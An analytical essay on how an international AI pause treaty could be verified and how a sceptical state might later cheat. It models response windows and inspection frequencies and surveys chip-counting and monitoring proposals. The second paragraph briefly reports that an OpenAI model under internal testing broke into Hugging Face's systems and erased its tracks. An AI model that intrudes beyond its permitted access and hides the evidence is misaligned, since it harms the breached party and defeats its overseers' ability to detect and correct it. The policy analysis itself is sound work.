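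A government can fear AI and still want more of it. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with threats to political security, such as a fake video of a senior leader that might cause unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership and more domestic technology in response, according to Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*. Fear of this kind would not reduce the value of a breakout and might increase it.

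People could also interpret an accident in several ways. The popular science writer Shimin Fang (2026), in *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？*, describes how an OpenAI model under internal testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and erased its tracks. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported it. Fang still dismisses superintelligence as science fiction but thinks the danger of AI escaping control is real and growing. The head of Hugging Face thought people were exaggerating the danger. An intelligence agency might have noticed mainly how good the model was at breaking in.

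The convinced state may change the sceptic's mind by insisting on limits. A government that presses for a cap and offers to pay for inspections shows that it thinks AGI is very valuable. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* quotes a speaker who had heard American laboratories describe how AI would transform the economy and who, in Xi Jinping's place, would find the American lead "nearly intolerable".

Even a small increase in a sceptical state's belief in AGI makes its cheating harder to deter. Suppose the state gives AGI a 5% chance and thinks its rival is twice as likely to press for limits if AGI is achievable as if it isn't. If the rival does press for limits, the state should raise its estimate to about 9.5%. In the basic cheating calculation, the chance of detection needed to deter it from cheating then rises from 27% to 44%.

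The sceptic may instead suspect a trick. Lee reports that when Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. A working AGI would be harder to dismiss. In *Winning arms races*, Gwern imagines that if the United States displayed one, Xi would declare a national emergency and set out to build China's own within a year.

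A government that comes to understand AGI may still not reach the convinced state's conclusions. The AI Futures Project expects Chinese leaders to revise their position once the stakes are clear. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, calls this an "awakening" theory and objects that the leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer less capable AI under their own control.

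American positions can also change quickly. In September, Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy", according to Lee. Two months later he announced that he and Xi would agree on "joint guardrails". An election could replace the president whose doubts had justified light checks.

### Why a late change is harder to contain

If a sceptical state is six months behind its rival in AI and starts a full secret programme at the beginning of a pause, it takes 12 months to catch up in Gan's simulation. This is twice its lag because 81% of its initial progress comes from techniques that spread from the rival, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. The rival has those 12 months to find the programme and respond.

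During the pause, both countries keep installing chips, but neither builds a better model. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A programme that starts later has the same models but more chips, so it catches up sooner. The response window falls to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. Inspectors who need ten months to find a violation would be quick enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

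The table gives the number of findings a month needed to deter the follower. The row for *Z* = 4 is Gan's.

| Value of control (*Z*) | Start of pause | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0192 | 0.0268 | 0.0402 |
| 4 | 0.0319 | 0.0445 | 0.0667 |
| 8 | 0.0578 | 0.0805 | 0.1208 |

Two states with Gan's baseline values would pay for at most 0.0556 findings a month. They could still deter a sceptic whose *Z* rose to 4 before month 18.9, but not one whose *Z* rose to 4 later. If *Z* rose to 8 at month 12, deterrence would take about 0.08 findings a month, slightly more than even that state would pay for.

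A treaty that had set lighter checks for the sceptic would stop deterring a breakout sooner. Suppose it provides 0.0192 findings a month on the sceptic's side, enough to deter a breakout at the starting value of *Z* = 3. If *Z* rises to 4 at month 12, those checks have a 15% chance of catching a breakout in time, less than half of what deterrence requires. At month 24 the chance is 10%.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* applies similar reasoning to Plan A, the agreement in the *AI 2040* scenario. Under the plan, computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Each tenfold increase would make AI's self-improvement about five times as fast, so a process that would have taken a year in 2030 might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Banned algorithms also accumulate, because companies must publish their research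 and the parties then decide which techniques are too dangerous to use. A cheat could adopt all the banned techniques at once.

These estimates assume that a cheat can use much of its computing power in secret. The AI Futures Project disputes this. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace. If so, the window would be longer, but perhaps not by much. In Gan's simulation, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds only a month and a half to its catch-up time, because the follower relies heavily on copying.

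A government that has changed its mind could also prepare openly before it cheats. If it built as much permitted computing power as the leader has, and its research capacity rose to match, it could make up a six-month lag in 4.4 months.

The sceptic may instead be the leader, as the United States would be if it were the side doubting AGI. In his main example, Gan sets the leader's window at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, and a leader's breakout becomes decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress, the window falls to 7.02 months after one year and 3.86 months after two. Deterring a leader at *Z* = 4 would then take 0.0546 findings a month at month 12 and 0.0992 at month 24.

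### Comply, renegotiate, leave or cheat

If the sceptic's *Z* rises from 3 to 4 at month 12 under the lighter checks, complying is worth 2.5 to it. Cheating is worth about 2.86, because it has an 85% chance of a breakout worth 3.2 and a 15% chance of a race worth 1.0. Leaving openly is worth only 1.0 if the rival restarts at once.

In this game, cheating is better than leaving unless detection is certain, because a state caught cheating ends up in the same race that leaving would have started. An additional penalty for cheating can reverse this. With an 80% chance of detection, a penalty of 0.55 would make cheating and leaving equally attractive. With a 15% chance, the penalty would have to exceed 12, more than twice what survival and control together are worth to the state.

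Treaties can also make cheating more attractive by making it hard to leave. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. During that year, the departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI, and if it tries to do so later, they may take action to stop it. A government that has come to want AGI would gain nothing by leaving on those terms, so it has a stronger motive to stay in and build AGI secretly. Scher and colleagues want these barriers because one departure might start a race to superintelligence. If the danger is as great as they think, an easy exit would defeat the purpose of the treaty.

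*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* gives more weight to withdrawal. It expects governments to change their views on AI faster than on most other policies, and warns that a state is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty. It recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to complete. The clause is mainly meant for the case where a country outside the agreement catches up, and the paper would omit it if no such country existed.

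Past treaties suggest that the choice between withdrawing and cheating depends partly on whether the advantage requires secrecy. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty openly in 2002 because it wanted missile defences, which it could hardly have built and tested in secret. The Biological Weapons Convention allows withdrawal with three months' notice, but no party has ever withdrawn. The Soviet Union, whose leaders had come to value biological weapons, stayed in the treaty and cheated. A secret AGI project resembles the Soviet programme because much of its value depends on the rival staying paused. A government that mainly wanted better AI for its companies would gain less from secrecy and might leave openly.

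Renegotiation could suit both sides, but a state that asks for it reveals that it has changed its mind. Its rival would probably respond with stricter checks, which would remove the 0.36 that the state could expect to gain by cheating. To give the state a reason to be open, the rival would have to offer something worth at least that much, such as a share of the benefits from a joint project. But if the rival always rewarded a state for saying it believed in AGI, sceptics would say so too.

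The parties would also need a procedure for settling disputes. A critic of the plan from the AI Futures Project objected that it offers none, except for each side to destroy the other's data centres. In the scenario, American and Chinese regulators disagree over a new training method in 2031, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a mutual ban. One of the scenario's authors replied that open research and mutual vulnerability would still be an improvement on the present, and invited better proposals. The critic is right that governments would hesitate to sign without knowing how such disputes would end. The lack of a procedure is especially serious if one party may later want different terms.

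The threat of destruction also depends on belief. Forethought worries most that a government would not carry it out, because it would also lose its own data centres and much of its economy. Only a government still convinced that uncontrolled AI was intolerably dangerous would accept that loss, and presidents and public opinion change. Forethought suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems as the danger grows. That would remove the dependence on belief, but a false alarm could then start the destruction without a human decision.

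### Terms to agree at the start

The shrinking window is the easiest change to plan for because it doesn't depend on what anyone believes. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter a state at *Z* = 4 rises by 17 to 24% every six months, so the treaty could require increases on a fixed timetable.

Reviews also have to be frequent. If they take place once a year, a follower that begins cheating just after the review at month 12 will catch up before month 21, and the next review isn't until month 24. Reviews every six months would prevent this for nearly two years, after which a cheating follower could catch up in less than six months.

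Nobody can observe a change of belief, so the parties could tie stricter checks to events likely to cause or follow one, such as a serious AI incident, a sudden increase in declared computing power or an AI system that can do most AI research unaided. They would have to agree on these triggers at the start, since a state that had come to want AGI would have a reason to block them later. They would also have to develop the stricter checks in advance, because some take years.

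A sincere sceptic should have little reason to resist terms under which certain events trigger stricter checks. If those checks would reduce its payoff by 5 and it sees a 5% chance that they will be triggered, its expected loss is 0.25. A hidden believer that sees a 50% chance has an expected loss of 2.5 and may also lose its opportunity to cheat. Strong resistance to triggers would therefore be some evidence of hidden belief, though a sceptic might also resist because it fears that its rival would manufacture an incident. A state that saw a trigger approaching might hurry to cheat before the stricter checks began.

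A short agreement needs less protection, because a breakout fails if the rival restarts on schedule before the cheating state has caught up. In Gan's simulation, a follower cannot overtake the leader within a 12-month pause. In a 24-month pause, it would have to start cheating within roughly the first 16 months to overtake, so a later change of mind would do little harm. A government that came to want AGI near the end could also wait for the agreement to expire.

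But a short pause leaves more danger than a long one. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race from the start, 27% after a 12-month pause, 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country completes its most advanced system. If the other country continues to the same point, the risk after a 24-month pause rises from 7% to 79%.

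*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends a five-year term with a possible two-year extension. It acknowledges that companies could use the last months to prepare for a burst of development, and that a known end date gives lobbyists a date to work towards. The full pause in Gan's example also fails long before five years, although a cap on training computation would allow some progress that a full pause forbids.

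Matched safety research would make staying in the agreement more valuable. In Gan's version, the follower does as much safety research as the leader, and both sides verify it. This lowers the assumed risk of catastrophe under the pause from 10% to 6.8% and raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. If checking the research adds nothing to the cost of monitoring, the agreement can last until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. Any extra monitoring cost shortens this extension, and an increase of about 27% cancels it.

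Matched research helps less when the sceptic's view changes a lot. If *Z* rises to 8 at month 12, it reduces the monitoring needed from 0.0805 to 0.0720 findings a month, but a rival at *Z* = 4 would pay for only 0.0591. It also does not restrain a government that has come to value AGI but still dismisses the danger, since that government sees no risk for the research to reduce.

Stopping the growth of computing power would address the shrinking window more directly. Forethought leans towards first halting new data centres and chip factories, while AI improves slowly through better software. With no new chips, Gan's window would stay at 12 months. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware, and the models might be harder to make safe.

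A sceptical state might also object more strongly to a freeze on chips than to a cap on training. According to Lee, China wants the use of AI agents and other new intelligent devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, which would take a lot of computing power. The convinced state would probably have to offer something in return for a freeze, or accept a shorter agreement.

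## Which checks could be relaxed for a sceptical state, and which could not

A sceptical state may stop doubting AGI while the agreement is in force, so its rival can safely relax only checks it could tighten again in time. Inspectors can double their visits within weeks, but cannot easily reconstruct two years of missing records on who bought which chips.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the work of verification in two. Inspectors must confirm that a state's declared uses of AI chips obey the rules, and they must rule out undeclared uses, both in known data centres and in hidden ones. Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers:

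- Security features inside AI chips could record what the chips do.
- Devices on the cables between chips could compare the passing data with the declared work.
- Sensors could measure power use and similar signals and check whether they match the declared work.
- Whistleblower programmes could encourage staff to report violations.
- Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
- Intelligence agencies could gather evidence without the other state's help.

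A full version of any one verification layer could verify compliance on its own, so using several together would let each make up for weaknesses in the others. The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. A determined state could probably get round the other three until engineers make substantial progress on them.

### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets out an approach in which each state declares its chips, and inspectors visit the data centres to count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. This could begin immediately. Later, timed signals between the chips and servers around the world could verify where the chips are. This method would spare the owner most visits and might reveal only the chips' approximate location, but it requires tamper-resistant chips.

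New chips are easiest to count at the factory. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a precedent from nuclear arms control. For two decades, American inspectors were stationed outside a Russian missile factory, where they X-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked what left a plant in Utah. If such monitoring failed for chips, the parties could ban the production of new ones, and If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* considers this alternative. A sceptical state that wants AI for its factories and hospitals would lose much more from a ban than from monitoring.

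Doubt about AGI does not justify an incomplete record of chips. Suppose a country's computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, and its rival waives the record for two years. By then, 94% of the country's computing power would be in chips that no outsider had counted. Inspectors could ask for old sales documents, but a state with something to hide would have had two years to falsify them.

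The nuclear system works in a similar way. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), treaties commit all but ten states not to acquire nuclear weapons. Those states must declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts. This duty applies even to a government that says nuclear weapons are useless. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some countries less intensively once it concludes that all their nuclear material is in peaceful use, but they must still account for the material.

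### Checking declared data centres

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are being used for. One method is to compare the work a data centre reports with the most work its chips could have done. If the reported work leaves too few chip-hours for a forbidden training run, the owner has shown that no such run took place.

Smaller runs are harder to rule out. A run at the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes about 560,000 hours on a single H100. A data centre with 10,000 H100s supplies 7.3 million chip-hours a month, so its owner would have to account for more than 92% of them to rule out such a run in that month. With 100,000 chips, the owner would have to account for more than 99%. To rule out a run a hundred times larger, the owner of the 100,000-chip data centre would have to account for only about a quarter of its chip-hours.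 A violator could also spread a run over several months or sites, which would leave a smaller gap in each record.

The owner could also invent its records. To catch this, inspectors could repeat a sample of the reported work and compare the results. They would need a data centre that both governments trusted to keep the code and data secret. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that a consortium of government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre and prototype other verification technology.

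Another method limits the connections between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions requires much less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could still run a chatbot but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code.

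A sceptical state mainly wants to use AI rather than train frontier models, so it could suit such a state to put most of its chips into isolated groups and reserve a few closely watched sites for permitted training. A state that secretly believed in AGI would lose much of its capacity to cheat if it accepted this arrangement. The limits protect poorly against small violations, because a single group of 128 H100s could still reach the draft treaty's low ceiling in about six months. They protect well against large ones, since a run a hundred times larger would take that group about 50 years.

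A state's low interest in AGI justifies relaxing the checks on what its chips are doing more than it justifies relaxing the chip count. The other side could rerun a smaller sample of the work, visit less often, or accept records that rule out only large violations. The sceptic would also value these concessions, because these checks risk exposing more secrets than a count does.

### Looking for undeclared chips

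A state might also keep undeclared chips. Tracking chips from the factory is the main safeguard, because secret data centres may be hard to spot. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that splitting training across many sites will lose little efficiency, so they would extend the rules to small data centres too. They expect satellites and spies to reveal another country's activity in broad terms, such as its investment in chips and power supply, but not the details of its computations.

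Staff might report a secret project that satellites miss. If 200 people knew about the project and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. But the Soviet biological weapons programme had dozens of sites and one decisive defector in about 18 years, which suggests that the individual chance can be much lower than 1%.

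A state's claim that it has no interest in AGI is a poor reason to search it less. The rival's own agencies would do most of the searching, which would place little burden on an honest sceptic. The sceptic might object to surprise visits to suspicious sites, especially military ones, and the treaty could limit how many the rival may demand each year. But if the rival gave up the right to these visits entirely, it would have no way to settle a suspicion.

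### The figures behind Plan A

Plan A, the agreement in the *AI 2040* scenario, is the most detailed public attempt to combine these checks. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the plan's first year. First, companies that have bought computing power equal to more than 10,000 H100s declare it. The parties then account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001% of the world total, or about 2,800 H100s. New training stops while each side fits the other's data centres with devices that can confirm the halt. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power.

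*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger and scenario contributor Scott Alexander, gives a similar figure of 98.5% for the share of existing chips located. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, reports a median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power, and predicts a similar figure for an American one.

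If 2,800 H100s are 0.001% of the world total in the scenario, 0.5% is the equivalent of 1.4 million. Nearly 800 H100s can reach the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in a month, so 1.4 million working together as efficiently could complete a run about 1,750 times larger in the same time. Plan A can tolerate this because it aims to keep a secret project slower than the open ones, not to enforce a low absolute cap. According to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. A count that is good enough for Plan A would therefore be far too loose for the draft treaty.

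The same percentage also allows more hidden chips as the world total grows. In the scenario, that total reaches the equivalent of 60 billion H100s in 2034. To keep the hidden stock at 1.4 million, the parties would then have to account for 99.998% of the total. Inspectors could not do that by searching for chips afterwards, but they may be able to if they count each new chip at the factory.

Cost is a weak argument for exempting the sceptical state. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, estimates that the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that verification would add 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre. For a $10 billion data centre, that is $10 million to $100 million.

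The time needed to develop verification is a bigger problem. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one device for existing chips in less than two years. In July 2026, Alexander still put Plan A's monitoring technology one to two years away. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data centre computations today, but that states could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, such as rapid progress in algorithms and a need to check even secret military uses. Friedman notes that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection, reliable reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

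*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* treats politics as a bigger threat to the deal than secret projects. It gives about a 50% chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years, and about a 20% chance that a secret project overtakes it or is on course to. If those estimates are roughly right, inspections that a sceptical government resents could do more harm by weakening its support for the deal than good by catching violations.

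Friedman's main objection is that a state may reject a deal even if it can verify every term. Plan A would give Chinese companies access to advanced algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington might refuse. A deal that preserved the American lead would look like containment to Beijing. In Friedman's words, "Verification cannot create a bargaining range" when one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable. Harack and colleagues point to deals that became possible only because verification improved, such as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. These positions are compatible. Better checks help when both governments like the terms but fear cheating. A sceptical state may fear cheating less than it dislikes the terms, and the convinced state might then achieve more by offering trade concessions or access to its models than by improving inspections.

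### Tightening the checks in time

Visits are the easiest check to increase. Suppose each visit has an independent 30% chance of exposing a secret programme. In the basic cheating calculation, a 27% chance of detection deters a state that puts the chance of AGI at 5%, so one visit within the response window is enough. Deterring a state that puts it at 50% requires an 82% chance of detection, which takes five visits.

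Visits every six months would be enough for the sincere sceptic at first, but not after two years, when the response window in Gan's example has shrunk to 5.74 months. With monthly visits, five would fall within the shorter window, just enough to deter the believer. The rival could switch to monthly visits as quickly as it could send more people, if the treaty already gave it the right to do so.

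Even monthly visits leave gaps. Kokotajlo worries that a laboratory could do forbidden work as soon as an auditor left, and prefers continuous public records of what research data centres are doing. For a sceptical state, devices could keep complete records from the start while inspectors read only a small sample. If the state's behaviour later raised concern, inspectors could read the rest, though they would have to do so before a breakout succeeded.

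The parties need to have the verification devices ready in advance. If the sceptic's data centres had none when its government changed its mind, designing, testing and fitting them could take longer than the breakout. Building a trusted data centre and training inspectors to understand how frontier models work could also take longer than that. Low interest in AGI can justify using these checks less, but not delaying the work needed to make them available.

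### Why an honest state might refuse inspectors

A government with no AGI programme may still refuse inspections. Coe and Vaynman explain this as a trade-off between transparency and security. A state refuses inspections if the secrets they might reveal to its rival matter more than the benefits of the deal.

A sceptical state is especially likely to refuse, because it gains less from the agreement but its military secrets are as valuable as anyone else's. Refusal can be misleading, as it was in Iraq, which secretly destroyed most of its undeclared chemical and biological weapons in 1991 but obstructed United Nations inspectors for years afterwards. Iraq had some reason to distrust the inspectors, because American intelligence used the inspections to spy on its leadership.

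Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a professed sceptic is a hidden believer. It asks for broad access to data centres, which 90% of hidden believers and 60% of sincere sceptics would refuse. A refusal should then raise its suspicion only to 27%. Now suppose it offers a method that protects secrets better, which only 15% of sincere sceptics would refuse, but still 90% of hidden believers. A refusal should then raise its suspicion to 60%. Better protection for secrets therefore makes inspections easier for sincere sceptics to accept, and makes a refusal stronger evidence of hidden belief.

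Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and that a treaty could also make the refusal itself a procedural violation. The second approach is safer for a sceptical state because the treaty could penalise a refusal without treating it as proof of a secret AGI project. Treating it as proof might push an honest government out of the agreement.

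### Why the sceptic needs inspectors too

The sceptic needs access to the convinced state's data centres, both to make its threat to respond credible and to disprove false rumours that might push it into cheating in self-defence. But access would be of little use without officials who can recognise a dangerous training run, and a state that considers AGI hype may have few of them. Kokotajlo warns that a small team of auditors might miss a dangerous run that a laboratory presented as harmless safety research. Plan A would publish almost all research activity, so that rival companies, foreign governments and independent experts could also look for violations, and the sceptic could rely partly on their expertise.

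This openness would also help anyone who wanted to cheat. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that secret projects could use 38% of total AI progress under full research transparency and 7% under the strictest secrecy. A sceptic that later came to want AGI would start with much of its rival's knowledge. Specialists from neutral countries could instead examine the convinced state's data centres on the sceptic's behalf and publish only their findings, but the sceptic would then have to trust the specialists.

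### Three ways to divide the checks

The two governments could accept identical checks. This is the simplest arrangement to explain and requires no judgement about what either side believes. It would also still work if the sceptic became convinced and its rival began to doubt. But the checks would have to be strict enough for the convinced state, and the sceptic might refuse to expose so much for an agreement it values little. Identical percentages can also be unequal. If one state has four times as many chips as the other, a rule that tolerates 1% of them going missing lets it hide four times as many. The parties should therefore agree on a maximum number of missing chips, not a percentage.

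Lighter checks on the sceptic would make signing less of a burden and let inspectors concentrate on the state with more reason to cheat. They work best when there is strong independent evidence of the sceptic's doubt and the agreement lasts only a short time. They fail if the sceptic is feigning doubt or later changes its mind. They also reward governments for understating their interest in AGI, and the convinced state may resent being inspected more intrusively than its rival.

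A third design sets a common minimum for both states and adds stricter checks if agreed triggers occur. The minimum would include the complete chip record, monitoring devices, protection for whistleblowers and a right to visit. At first, inspectors would visit the sceptical state less often and read less of its data.

The next table compares the rival's expected costs, using illustrative numbers. As in the earlier example, an undetected breakout costs the rival 100 and light checks catch 30% of violations. Strict checks deter the state and cost 5 more than light ones. The common minimum costs 2 more than light checks, and stepping it up to strict checks costs another 3. The triggers work in time in 80% of cases.

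| Chance that the sceptic comes to want AGI | Equal strict checks | Lighter checks on the sceptic | Common minimum with triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 5 | 7 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 5 | 14 | 5.3 |

Lighter checks give the smallest expected loss when the chance that the sceptical state changes its mind is below about 4%, the common minimum does so between about 4% and 18%, and strict checks do so above that. Even at 20%, the common minimum would be better than strict checks if insisting on strict checks carried a 1% chance of ending the negotiations, because the rival loses 40 without an agreement in the earlier example.

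The result depends heavily on the triggers. If they worked only half the time, the common minimum would cost 5.7 at a 10% chance of a change of mind, more than strict checks would. Triggers are also less useful against a government that believed in AGI all along, because it need not do anything new that would set them off. Friedman points out that even supposedly trustless verification depends on classification rules, standards of evidence and bodies that settle disputes. Triggers need all three, and the state under suspicion would have a strong incentive to dispute them while the response window ran down.

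Until the new devices are ready, inspectors would have to rely on visits, interviews and physical access, the checks a secretive sceptic is likely to resent most. The window is longest at the start of a pause, so fewer visits are enough then. If the devices take two years, they could arrive as the window becomes too short for occasional visits. If they take five, either the sceptic would have to accept much more frequent visits in the meantime or the parties would have to stop adding chips.
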